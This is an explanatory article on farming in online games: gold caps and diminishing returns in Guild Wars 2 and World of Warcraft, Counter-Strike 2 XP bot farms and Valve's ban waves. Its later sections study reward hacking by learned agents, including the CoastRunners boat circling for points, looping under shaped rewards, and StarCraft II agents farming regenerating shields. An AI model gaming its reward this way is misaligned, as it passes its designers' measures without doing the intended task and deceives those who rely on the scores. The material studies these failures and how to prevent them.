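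ArenaNet's *Farming and Loot Scaling* (2007) explains that the studio dropped these measures in 2007 and changed the payout instead. Solo farmers had been collecting at least eight times as much new gold as group members, and up to 30 times as much if they found an easy target. At 20 times the average, ten computers running bots could collect as much gold as 200 ordinary players. ArenaNet reduced gold and common loot for solo farmers to two or three times the normal rate, but did not reduce rare drops. Selling a rare item to another player, like selling hemp in New World, adds no new money to the game. Bots could still farm rare items, so the change protected the currency more than it protected honest sellers.

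Guild Wars 2 introduced diminishing returns, which lower the reward each time a player repeats an activity. In *ArenaNet explains purpose of Guild Wars 2's diminishing rewards system*, Petitte quotes the designer Jon Peters, who described them as a safety net for the economy "when we aren't there to deal with the offender". In dungeons, the first completion paid 20 silver and each repetition paid 2, according to the Guild Wars 2 Wiki.

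The table below applies a cap of 30 and this payout rule to the same dungeon, counting only the completion reward in silver.

| Attempted runs | No limit | Cap of 30 | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 38 |
| 30 | 600 | 600 | 78 |
| 120 | 2,400 | 600 | 258 |

Diminishing returns cut the income of a bot that runs nonstop by 89%, compared with 75% for the cap, and they never shut anyone out of a dungeon. They are also harder to get around with extra accounts. Earning the full 2,400 silver takes four accounts under the cap, but 120 accounts making one run each under diminishing returns. However, a person who makes ten runs loses four-fifths of the reward under diminishing returns and nothing under the cap.

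Operators and players can also look for places where the penalty doesn't apply. Until 14 November 2012, the dungeon rule didn't work on some servers, and people moved to those servers. Guild Wars 2 Wiki's *Talk:Diminishing returns* (2013) notes that the dungeon penalty applied to the whole account, so changing characters didn't avoid it. Changing characters did help with outdoor events. In the forum thread *Diminishing Returns and the Silverwastes*, a player described returning to an area after months away, hitting the penalty within half an hour, and having to switch characters or accept much lower rewards.

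Peters admitted early on that some thresholds were "just too harsh" and promised to adjust them. In April 2016 ArenaNet removed diminishing returns from events in the areas of its Heart of Thorns expansion, according to Guild Wars 2 Wiki's *Game updates/2016-04-19* (2016). The studio also put a hard daily cap on treasure chests in one region, the Domain of Istan, when players farmed it too intensively, as Mein-MMO's *Guild Wars 2 nerfs popular farming event and that’s a good thing* reports.

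### Blizzard's measures since the cap

Neither kind of rule reduces the demand for gold. Blizzard Watch's *Blizzard banned 74,000 accounts for botting in WoW Classic* (2020) argued that bots would keep coming as long as gold was worth real money, and recommended the WoW Token, which Blizzard already sold in the modern game. One player buys a token from Blizzard for real money and sells it in the game for gold to another player, who exchanges it for playing time. Blizzard thereby competes with the gold sellers, which lowers g in the formula above.

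Blizzard resisted adding the WoW Token to Classic until 2023, when it introduced the token in Wrath Classic, the recreation of the second expansion. Blizzard's *Thoughts on WoW Token in Wrath Classic* called the fight against bots "an unwinnable war as long as there is money to be made". The company had closed 73,057 World of Warcraft accounts in two weeks, about twice the pace of June 2020. The developers argued that the token would do little harm in Wrath Classic because players could already cover ordinary expenses through ordinary play. Many players were unconvinced, and some accused the company of wanting a share of the gold trade.

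Blizzard has since tried other approaches. In early 2024 its developers announced new detection technology but warned, in remarks published by Wowhead, that bots can become more visible after a ban wave because the farms start again with new accounts. Kicevski (2024) reports in *Account Restrictions Rollout for WoW Classic’s 20th Anniversary Realms* that the company restricted trading by new players when the Anniversary realms opened in November 2024.

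In January 2026 Blizzard prohibited organised boosting businesses on those realms, including ones that charged only in-game gold. Individuals and guilds may still sell their help through the game's chat channels. Blizzard also kept its ban on raids in which players bid gold for the loot and share the proceeds, according to GamesRadar+'s *These people are just delusional*. Both practices give players a reason to want large amounts of gold.

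Blizzard acted most recently in November 2026, in response to the Blackmaw Hold loot error in World of Warcraft: Forever. According to Output Lag, farming the dungeon earned 160 gold an hour. Blizzard corrected the loot on 16 November without mentioning it in the published list of fixes, and at first left the farmed gold in circulation. Players were furious. GamesRadar+'s *WoW Forever economy takes a hit* quotes one who wrote, "This is worse than the bots at this point".

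Blizzard announced the gold removal and suspensions a day later. Unlike those penalties, the loot change didn't depend on what each player had known. It also let honest players enter the dungeon as often as before, which the 2020 cap had not.

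## Experience-farming bots in Counter-Strike 2

Counter-Strike 2 is a team shooter from Valve, which also runs the online game shop Steam. It replaced Counter-Strike: Global Offensive in September 2023. Players earn experience points (XP) in matches, and once a week an account with enough XP receives items that its owner can sell for real money. Bots have farmed these items on such a scale that Valve banned 960,000 accounts in one day in March 2026.

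### How experience turns into money

An account's first new XP rank each week earns a "care package" of four items, of which the player keeps two, according to Dot Esports' *CS2 launch features new store page and fresh take on weekly rewards*. Karaś (2026), in *Kto grał w deathmatch w CS2, ten w cyrku się nie śmieje*, a first-hand account from the Polish magazine CD-Action, adds that one of the four is always a weapon case and one or two are usually skins.

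A skin changes only how a weapon looks. A case contains a random skin and opens only with a key, which Valve sells for about 8 złoty (roughly $2). Most skins are worth very little, but a few sell for thousands of dollars, so people gamble on cases and will buy them sealed. In August 2026, the cases then dropping sold for between 1 and 7 złoty. Tampere University's *How Valve is trying to re-shape the Counter-Strike skin ecosystem* explains that owners can sell their items on Steam or on third-party websites. Valve also earns money from farmed cases, because whoever opens one has to buy a key.

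The XP awarded for a match depends on the mode. In deathmatch, players score points for kills and return to life soon after dying. Casual is a relaxed version of the main game, and Wingman is a short two-against-two version. The Counter-Strike wiki on Fandom lists the rates, along with a weekly bonus that at first adds three XP for every one earned and later tapers off. If an account needs 5,000 XP for its next rank, it has to earn only about 1,250 XP from matches because the bonus supplies the rest.

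| Mode | XP rate | Needed for 1,250 XP |
|---|---|---|
| Deathmatch | 0.2 × score | 6,250 points |
| Casual | 4 × score | 313 points |
| Wingman | 15 × rounds won | 84 rounds |
| Competitive and Premier (ranked modes) | 30 × rounds won | 42 rounds |

The deathmatch rate is uncertain. Refrag (2024) also gives 0.2, but Dust2.in's *Valve bans bugged XP lobby exploiters* (January 2025) gives 0.5, which would lower the requirement to 2,500 points.

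The bonus and the package both reward an account's first hours of play each week far more than its later ones. Valve also reduces further XP gains for accounts that earn a lot in a week, and Refrag puts the threshold at 11,166 XP. As with diminishing returns in Guild Wars 2, an operator gains little by running one account all day but can still run many accounts for a few hours each.

### From idle time to experience

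Counter-Strike: Global Offensive used to give players cases after a certain amount of playtime. Dot Esports describes users who collected them without playing by sitting idle on community servers, which Valve does not run. On 9 June 2023, Valve began awarding the case for a player's first new XP rank of the week. Kicevski (2023), in *New Updates for Counter-Strike*, expected this to encourage regular play.

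XP is a better proxy for play than time is. An account that stands still in deathmatch scores nothing, but under the old time-based rule it could earn a case just as an active player could. Cases were still worth money, however, so operators who had been accumulating playing time now had a reason to earn XP. A new rank now came with an item they could sell, whereas rank had been of little use to bot operators in Aion.

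The change also moved farming to Valve's official servers, where bots had to join matches to earn XP. Idle accounts on community servers had probably bothered few people, but the bots were now in matches with people who were trying to play.

By November 2023, players were complaining about crowds of level 1 accounts joining their matches. One player had started a game just to look around the map Office when a group of these accounts joined and kicked them out. Kicevski (2023), in *Farming bots are disrupting regular Counter-Strike 2 players quite frequently*, blames the new drop rule. The timing fits but doesn't prove this, because Valve had launched Counter-Strike 2 in the meantime. The new game also replaced the old weekly drop with the care package, according to Dust2.us' *CS2 Launch Update*.

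### Inside a farmed match

Dust2.in's *Case farms* describes how a typical farm worked in 2024. The operator ran many copies of the game at once, and scripts brought the accounts together on one official deathmatch server. The bots kicked out any human players, then moved around and shot one another for points. Once a batch of accounts had received its items, the software shut those accounts down and started the next batch.

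Bots were also a problem in Casual mode. In January 2025, a player complained on the Valve Developer Community page *Talk:BOT SERVER* that they had tried about 20 times in one day to join a Casual match on the map Dust II, and that each time the fake accounts filling the server had voted them out.

The scoring rule rewards the mutual shooting because Deathmatch points turn into XP at the same rate whether the victim is a skilled opponent or another of the operator's bots. Karaś points out that a player doesn't need to win, cooperate or know the map to collect this XP. Switching accounts is also worthwhile because each account can get only one package a week.

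Players can vote to kick out someone who is spoiling a match, a system designed on the assumption that each account belongs to a real person. An operator who controls most of the accounts on a server can therefore use the vote to kick out the only real player there. Kicking people out earns no XP, but Kicevski suspects that the bots do it to avoid being reported.

Some farms also sell wins in ranked matches. Their bots fill every place but one and let the paying customer win.

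The bots that Karaś met in the summer of 2026 played alongside people and killed them constantly. They ran fixed routes or spun in circles, and could turn 180 degrees and hit an opponent's head almost instantly. They ignored players who had just respawned, because the game briefly protects them from damage. The cruder bots always aimed for the head. Karaś guesses that the better-disguised ones kept their headshot rate to about 50%.

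These bots were also unreliable, sometimes dropping out in waves and leaving four or five players in a match that had started with 16. This hardly mattered to the operator, because a bot that lost one match had the rest of the week to earn its XP. The bots in Dust2.in's account followed scripts, unlike the agents that researchers have trained to play shooters.

Estimates of what the farms earn are unreliable. The best-known figure, more than $600,000 in a month for a single farm, comes from posts on X by Gabe Follower, a Counter-Strike pundit who published leaked photos and videos of a farm in China. Dust2.us repeats the claim without independent evidence in *CS2 pundit provides insight into bot farm operations in China*, and reports that most drops sell for only a couple of cents.

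Earning $600,000 a month would take about 3.5 million accounts if each sold two items a week at two cents apiece. If each instead sold one case a week for a dollar, it would take about 140,000. bo3.gg's *Valve Cracks Down on Armory Bot Farms and XP Farmers* (2026) describes the largest botnets as having more than 60,000 accounts. The claim could be true, but only with an enormous farm, high case prices or some very lucky skin drops.

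### Human players and the Armory

In October 2024 Valve added a second reward for earning XP. Players can buy an Armory Pass, which lets them earn credits for items as they gain XP on official servers, according to Steam Support's *CS2*. A pass costs $16 and yields up to 40 credits, which players call stars, and an account can have up to five passes active at once, according to Dust2.us' *How does the Armory Pass work?*. XP from any game mode counts toward these credits.

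Bots also farmed the Armory. According to bo3.gg, operators saved up stars and bought new cases and collections as soon as Valve released them, which made market prices fall sharply. The operators had to buy passes first, so Valve earned money from the farming.

Human players found loopholes just as quickly. In August 2024, according to patch notes on Dust2.in, Valve began giving Casual players an extra score point for every round in which they hurt an enemy. Valve presumably wanted to reward participation. When the Armory opened, EarlyGame reported that players were filling the middle of Dust II with fire grenades within seconds of each round's start, because burning opponents counted as damage. In deathmatch, players met at agreed spots and took turns killing each other with knives.

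Valve responded a day after the Armory's release by excluding knife and grenade damage from the score in Casual, Competitive and Wingman. Bullet damage still counted, so players on opposing teams agreed to meet in a tunnel and shoot each other. The patch note did not mention deathmatch, where the knife trading had taken place.

Some players also exploited a bug that let them start a deathmatch server that converted score to XP at the Casual rate, 4 XP per point instead of 0.5. They could collect up to 60 stars, enough for one and a half passes, in under half an hour. Access was by invitation, mostly for well-known streamers and their friends. In January 2025, Valve banned the accounts involved from trading for a year.

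### The ban wave of March 2026

Valve had been banning farming accounts for years. At the end of April 2024, the tracking site CS Stats recorded a steep rise in bans, which a security researcher known as killa linked to the farms. Another wave of bans came with the game's April 2025 update. The Counter-Strike writer Jimmy Young reports that one well-known farmer lost 179 of 333 accounts in that wave, after using them for only six months. In January 2026, some operators lost 30% to 90% of their accounts while others lost none, and bo3.gg found the largest botnets still active on deathmatch servers in Africa and Australia.

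The March wave was far larger. Ido Magal, who leads the Counter-Strike 2 project, confirmed it in a reply to Reddit users who had noticed a jump in bans. "Yesterday we banned 960,000 farming bot accounts", he wrote, in a post that PCGamesN's *Valve VAC bans a million CS2 accounts in one day* quotes in full. He said user reports had helped the investigation and asked for more.

Outlets disagree about whether the bans happened on 25 or 26 March. Kulundzic, in *Valve Bans 960,000 CS2 Bot Accounts*, dates them to 26 March and Magal's post to the day after. *Valve just nuked 960k CS2 accounts in a day* gives 25 March, citing Eurogamer Portugal and the Spanish outlet Vandal. The later date is better supported, because an independent tracker showed bans rising sharply that day, according to TweakTown's *Counter-Strike developer confirms nearly 1 million bots have been banned*. Time zones may explain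 the difference, since late evening on 25 March at Valve's offices near Seattle was already 26 March in Europe.

A rival figure of 970,000 bans also seems to come from TweakTown. Esports News UK's *Counter-Strike 2 Developer Confirms Nearly 1 Million Bots Banned* repeats it but credits TweakTown, so it is not a separate count. Both outlets attribute the number to Magal, but the figure in Magal's post is 960,000.

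The tracker in TweakTown's report showed about 17,000 bans, less than 2% of Magal's total. It covers ranked modes but not deathmatch, where most of the bots were. Without Magal's post, the public would have had little idea how large the ban wave was.

The bans were permanent, and PCGamesN describes them as VAC (Valve Anti-Cheat) bans. An account with such a ban can't play on protected servers or send items to other accounts, so anything still in its inventory is stuck there. Valve accepts no appeals but sometimes reverses its own mistakes. In January 2026, it lifted a small number of wrongful bans, including one on a designer of the map Alpine.

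### Where the bots went

Operators may respond to a new rule by moving to another part of the game. The fullest account of such moves is *Valve Just Wiped Out Another Round of CS2 Farms*, from SIH, a site for people who trade Counter-Strike items. SIH reports that the farms began in deathmatch, moved to private lobbies with bots on both sides after Valve cut deathmatch XP, and then moved to Wingman.

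Bot operators plausibly choose Wingman because it awards XP for rounds won and a match has only four places, so one operator can fill them all. Two of the operator's accounts then earn 15 XP each per round, whichever side wins. In deathmatch, an account needs 75 points to earn 15 XP, at 0.2 XP per point. Rounds won seem like a better proxy for skill than deathmatch points because one side has to lose, but they don't measure skill when one operator controls both sides.

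There is little evidence for SIH's sequence. No other outlet seems to have reported the XP cut or the private lobbies. The published deathmatch rates would fit a cut if Valve raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 after May 2024 and later lowered it. But the Fandom table that would show the lower rate is undated, and one of the figures may be wrong.

Other reports suggest that bots spread to other modes but also stayed in deathmatch. In January 2026, bo3.gg found them in deathmatch, Wingman and Arms Race, a mode in which each kill gives the player a new weapon. In August, more than four months after the big ban wave, Karaś still found deathmatch full of bots, often outnumbering human players. 24 Канал's *Кількість гравців у Counter-Strike 2 досягла найнижчого рівня з січня 2024 року* (2026) also describes farms in deathmatch and Wingman.

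There is somewhat better evidence that Valve's later bans focused on Wingman. ExitLag's *CS2 VACnet Update* (2026), a blog post from a software vendor, reports more than 52,000 bans on 19 June and says they targeted people farming drops in that mode. SIH says the same of all the summer waves, and attributes this to the obvious pattern a Wingman farm leaves, in which the same small groups of accounts always play each other. Aion's party-playing bots left a similar pattern. In deathmatch, bots play alongside people, and Valve would risk banning someone who had just left the keyboard.

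| Date in 2026 | Accounts banned | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 January | Thousands | bo3.gg |
| February | More than 42,000 in two days | SIH |
| 26 March | 960,000 | Magal, quoted by PCGamesN |
| June | More than 99,000 in the month | 24 Канал |
| 25–26 July | 38,820 | SIH |
| August | More than 97,000 in two waves | 24 Канал |

Only the March figure comes from Valve. Outside trackers compile the later figures from public Steam data, and their counts can differ widely. SIH notes that one tracker counted 3,854 bans for 25 July and another counted 21,042. No comparable wave seems to have made the news in autumn 2026, though Valve didn't openly announce most of the earlier waves either.

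Frequent small ban waves might hurt operators more than one big wave. Like Blizzard's dungeon cap, the limit of one package a week restricts what each account can earn, so an operator's profit depends mainly on how many weeks an account survives. Suppose an account costs 60 złoty to set up and the operator sells one case a week from it for 4 złoty. The operator recovers the cost after 15 weeks. If Valve bans the account after four weeks, it has brought in only 16 złoty, compared with 104 złoty after six months.

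SIH makes much the same argument and quotes an operator whose accounts fell from more than 250 to about ten. It also acknowledges that farms return within a couple of weeks, after operators buy new accounts and adjust their software.

Bans also recover little of what the bots have already collected. SIH reports a scan of nearly 21,500 inventories from the wave of 6 August, in which 19,962 were worth less than a dollar. Only 78 were worth more than $100. The bots had apparently passed most of their items on to a few storage accounts, much as Aion's bots mailed theirs to collectors. The scan put the total value of the frozen items at between $38,000 and $55,000. (SIH's readers have a stake in item prices, and its data come from private trackers, so these figures are best treated as rough.)

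### Bots in the player count

Steam publishes how many accounts are running each game, and journalists use the number to measure popularity. Each farming bot adds one to the count while it runs. Operators have no particular reason to raise this number, so any inflation is a by-product of farming for items. Dust2.us' *Valve bans nearly a million bot farming accounts* reports that after the March ban wave, one player joked about a "rough day at Valve HQ" when the player count dropped by a million.

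The number of accounts running Counter-Strike 2 fell during 2026. According to 24 Канал, it averaged 1.08 million in February, with a peak of more than 1.71 million. The average then fell every month, reaching 825,257 in August, when the peak of 1,331,274 was the lowest since January 2024. 24 Канал attributes the decline mainly to the bans but concedes that it is hard to say how many of the missing accounts were bots rather than people.

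Bots must have inflated the player count somewhat, but the bans probably don't explain most of the fall. The average number of concurrent players dropped by about 255,000. To account for that whole drop, the 960,000 accounts banned in March would each have had to run for about 45 hours a week. They probably ran for less, because earning the weekly package takes only a limited amount of XP and farms therefore rotate their accounts. At ten hours a week each, the banned accounts would have added about 57,000 to the average, less than a quarter of the fall.

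The timing also points to other causes. If bots had made up a large share of the player count, it should have dropped sharply after the bans on 26 March, but Kulundzic reports no such drop and a peak of 1.43 million players on 27 March. Bot operators could hardly have replaced hundreds of thousands of accounts overnight, although many of the banned accounts may have been inactive at the time.

The peak fell by about 380,000, much more than the average. If only bots had left, both would have fallen by the same amount, because a farm that runs around the clock adds the same number of accounts at busy and quiet hours. In percentage terms the two falls were nearly equal, at 22% and 24%, as expected if most of the loss were people who play at the usual times of day. This is a rough test, since a monthly peak records a single moment and a popular update can raise it.

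Some of the decline may also be seasonal, and the later bans must have removed some bots too. Valve could work out the bots' share because it knows which accounts it banned and how long each had been running, but it has not published those figures.

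## The CoastRunners boat that circled instead of finishing

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Unlike farming bots in World of Warcraft and Counter-Strike, which repeat what a person scripted, the agent learned a repetitive way of collecting points through training. The case has become one of the best-known examples of reward hacking.

### What happened in the lagoon

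The original account is OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most CoastRunners players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But they score by hitting targets laid out along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

OpenAI used this score as the reward function and included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems race. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, which was natural because a person who races along the route hits targets on the way.

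The agent instead found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle, timing its laps to knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored more than it could have by completing the course normally. On average it scored 20% more than human players.

Anyone who saw only the benchmark result would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do. The post gives no raw scores and doesn't describe the human players. If they were trying to finish, as most people do, the 20% difference is a poor measure of skill because the agent and the players were doing different things.

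Later accounts vary in the details. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran its experiments through Universe, its own software for training agents. Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic with Amodei, remembered a single high-scoring barrel in his 2025 talk *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. The post mentions three targets and is probably more reliable, since he and Amodei wrote it at the time. In the talk, Clark also recalled Amodei saying of the boat, "It explains the safety problem". He argued that a language model trained on a rough measure of helpfulness is in the same position as the boat. Both are rewarded on a proxy, but an unhelpful answer that scores well can be much harder to spot than the boat's failure, which was obvious in the video.

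### Why circling pays

OpenAI didn't publish the point values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose finishing the race yields 2,000 points, takes 60 seconds and ends the run. Each loop in the lagoon takes 8 seconds and yields 300 points. The run lasts at most two minutes, and the lagoon is on the route, so reaching it adds no travel time.

In two minutes the boat can complete 15 loops and collect 4,500 points, more than twice what it would get for finishing. A circling boat has already scored more by the time a racing boat crosses the line, because seven loops take 56 seconds and yield 2,100 points. The boat could also circle first and then finish.

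| Plan for a two-minute run | Finish pays 2,000 | Finish pays 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Seven loops, then finish | 4,100 | 5,100 |
| Circle throughout | 4,500 | 4,500 |

The last column shows why a bigger prize for finishing only partly fixes the problem. With 3,000 points at the finish, the best plan is to complete seven loops and then finish the race. However large the prize, finishing immediately gives up the 2,100 points that the boat could have collected first.

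The loop works because the targets reappear, so the boat can keep scoring from them for as long as the run lasts. If each target gave points only once, circling would yield 300 points in total, and the boat would have to go elsewhere for more. Similarly, World of Warcraft bots used resets to bring back a dungeon's enemies, and StarCraft II agents later exploited an enemy's regenerating shields.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes such failures as likely when the real goal is highly rewarding but hard to revisit, while a step on the way to it is easy to revisit. If the reward function gives even a little reward for that step, the agent may do best by staying there.

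Their example has three states: a waiting state that gives no points, a stepping stone that takes away 1 point, and a goal that gives many points and returns the agent to the waiting state. Suppose the goal gives 100 points and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns 99 points, or roughly 1 point per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly rewards the stepping stone with 5 points. An agent that stays on it collects 5 points per step, about five times what a full cycle earns under the mistaken reward. Under the intended reward, it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

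CoastRunners roughly fits this pattern. A boat can finish a race only once, but the targets meant to lead players along the course reappear within seconds.

Awarding points for each target only once would stop the boat from circling. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward functions written by language models, notes that one-time bonuses prevent repeated collection but can still change which route an agent prefers. In CoastRunners, a boat might hit every target once and still never cross the finish line.

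### Potential-based reward shaping

Researchers often add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent rewarded only at the finish may never get there by chance. The practice caused problems long before CoastRunners. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

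Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version of the problem. A bicycle loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. A direct ride earns 106 points, 6 for three forward steps and 100 for the goal, but the bicycle can earn more by making 107 round trips.

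The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for positions closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full, and F is the change in potential.

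Suppose the agent moves from A to B to C and back to A. With γ = 1, the additional rewards add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The same happens in a loop of any length, because the sum is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, and a loop ends in the state where it started. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each forward step. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

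Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse behaviour optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

When the discount factor γ is below 1, the additional rewards around a loop don't cancel exactly, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps may still give a positive reward. But the discounted sum of these rewards from a given start is the same however the agent behaves, so the agent can't gain by looping.

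In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested how much the form of the bonus matters. Their agents had to cross a small grid through a gap in either a wall or a line of lava that ended the run if they touched it. One group of 20 agents received a bonus for each move that reduced their straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for moving away. None of them learned the task, and in tests they looped in almost every run. Of the 20 agents with no bonus, 19 learned it. When the researchers used the same distance as a potential, 17 of 20 learned it.

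The careless bonus was much worse than no bonus, and the potential-based one was safer but didn't help. Early in training, agents with the straight-line potential also died in the lava more than twice as often as agents with no bonus. The method requires the potential to be zero wherever a run ends, and every other position had a negative potential, so stepping into lava brought an immediate gain. A potential based on the shortest open path did speed up learning in the lava task. But when the researchers narrowed the agents' view, 3 of 10 agents with this potential got stuck in loops on the simpler wall task, and the researchers couldn't establish why. Such failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees which behaviour is best but not that training will find it.

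### When the score itself is the problem

Potential-based shaping would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling. It preserves whatever behaviour is best under the original reward, which here was the game's score, and circling in the lagoon already scored higher than finishing the race.

To illustrate with the invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had added a potential that starts at −1,000, rises as the boat approaches the finish line, and is set to zero whenever a run ends, whether at the line or when time runs out. With γ = 1, every run would gain 1,000 points. Finishing at once would yield 3,000 points and circling throughout 5,500, so circling would still be ahead by 2,500.

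Krakovna and colleagues describe the target points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. This description makes sense if finishing is the real reward and the targets are a bonus to help the agent get there. The points are then not potential-based, because a loop in the lagoon adds 300 points instead of zero. But the agent in OpenAI's account had no separate reward for finishing that shaping could have preserved. To use potential-based shaping, the researchers would first have had to write a reward function for winning races, and then they would not have needed the game's score.

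Dharna and colleagues conclude that a reward function can't be judged apart from its environment. Rewarding a player for collecting items along a path seems sensible, but if the items reappear, the player can keep collecting them instead of finishing. They think the boat probably wouldn't have circled forever if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the course had lacked a lagoon.

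This is a guess about a hypothetical course, but the arithmetic supports it. Suppose the targets in the invented example took so long to reappear that a loop lasted 70 seconds. In two minutes the boat could complete one loop for 300 points, and would then have too little time left to finish the race. Racing would be the best plan, even though every target and the finish would be worth the same number of points as before, so a researcher who read only the scoring rules couldn't tell the two courses apart.

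### Did the agent do anything wrong?

The agent had only the score to go on, so collecting points was a reasonable thing to do. Dharna and colleagues note that human players can keep a hierarchy of goals in mind and see that the targets matter less than the race. The agent had no information about such a hierarchy. The circling was a sign that the algorithm worked, as was the flipped Lego block.

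But OpenAI had put the game in a benchmark for racing, and the agent it got didn't race. Although the objection shows who was at fault, the result is no more useful.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) faced the same objection in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which presents a set of small test environments, including a boat race based on CoastRunners. Each environment has a reward function that the agent receives and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. The researchers concede that it can seem unfair to judge an agent by a standard it never sees, but reply that such situations are likely to arise in real uses where safety matters, and that better algorithms might find the right behaviour even from a flawed reward.

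In the boat race environment, the boat is supposed to travel clockwise around a wall. It loses 1 point per step and earns 3 for entering any of four arrow tiles in the right direction. A lap takes eight steps and earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off a single arrow for eight steps earns the same visible reward, but the hidden score is zero. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the same environment. Its boats had to be trained on the hidden score to behave well, because a boat trained only on the visible reward learned by itself to step on and off an arrow.

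One way to handle a flawed reward is to have the agent treat the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops methods for this. Its agent assumes that the designer chose a reward that works in the training environment, and it acts cautiously in new situations where the reward might be misleading. This could help a boat that first encountered a lagoon after training, but it would be less useful in CoastRunners, where the reward already failed on the training course.

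OpenAI suggested training agents to imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race, or training them on many racing games so they learn what such games usually reward. It also thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. But Marklund and colleagues show that when people prefer a clip because it looks likely to lead to success, the usual training method can reward the agent as if it had already succeeded. A boat trained this way might collect reward by staying just short of the finish line.

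## Learned agents in StarCraft II and Doom

OpenAI took the CoastRunners reward directly from the game's score. Researchers who trained agents to fight in the strategy game StarCraft II and the shooter Doom chose their own rewards, and their agents also found loopholes. These cases date from before 2025, but two of the StarCraft researchers gave first-hand accounts in the collection that Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026.

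### Farming shields in StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presented 14 small battles that test whether learned agents can cooperate. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it. The game's built-in AI, a script that doesn't learn, commands the enemy. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

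The researchers wanted agents that win as often as possible. But learning from a reward for winning alone is "prohibitively hard" in most of the battles, according to *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tested a training method called MA-Trace on them. The default reward therefore also pays for progress. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which still uses this reward, gives a formula that amounts to

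reward = damage dealt + 10 × enemies killed + 200 for a win

Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that attackers must deplete before they can reduce a unit's health. The agents earn as many points for damaging a shield as for damaging health. But a shield recharges if the unit isn't hit for a while, and the agents lose no points when it does.

Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit shield regeneration. They repeatedly shot away a Protoss unit's shield and let it recover when they could have killed the unit. Counter-Strike 2 bots do something similar when they shoot one another for points, since the bots they kill respawn.

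In one battle, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight hand to hand. A Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). Killing all five therefore earns 750 points for damage, 50 for the kills and 200 for the win, or 1,000 in total. Each time a shield grows back, the Stalkers can earn another 50 points by destroying it again, so four regrown shields are worth as much as the 200 for the win.

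For example, suppose that near the end of a battle one Zealot is left, with 10 points of health and no shield. Just over 150 time steps remain, and it takes 15 steps in total for the shield to grow back and the Stalkers to remove it again. These numbers are invented, but the rewards and the size of the shield are real. Both research teams used a discount factor of 0.99, so each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%.

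| Plan | Points | Discounted points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the Zealot at once | 220 | 220 | Win |
| Remove its shield ten times and never kill it | 500 | 239 | Defeat |
| Remove its shield ten times, then kill it | 720 | 288 | Win |

The plan with the highest return still wins the battle, but not until just before time runs out. Discounted to the start, the delayed kill and victory are worth only 49 points, so agents that mistime the ending lose little.

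This may explain why MA-Trace agents got worse at beating five Zealots with further training on the same reward. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that the agents soon learned to win almost every time, but later their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The researchers concluded that the agents were keeping enemies alive to earn more reward by damaging their shields again after they recovered. This required few new skills, because Stalkers beat Zealots by shooting and running away, and running away gives the shields time to recover.

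The researchers could spot the problem because they tracked the win rate separately from the reward. The reward alone might have hinted at it, since the benchmark scales it so that an ordinary perfect battle scores about 20. *DFAC Framework* (2021) notes that scores can exceed 20 if enemies heal. But a score above 20 isn't proof of farming, because some shields also recover while agents are trying to win.

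Dharna and colleagues write that the benchmark's designers patched the exploit, but don't explain how. The patch evidently didn't eliminate it, since MA-Trace found the same trick two years later. One possible remedy is to subtract points when a shield grows back, so that a full cycle earns nothing. This would work like the potential-based shaping described for CoastRunners, with a potential that rises as the enemies' combined health and shields fall.

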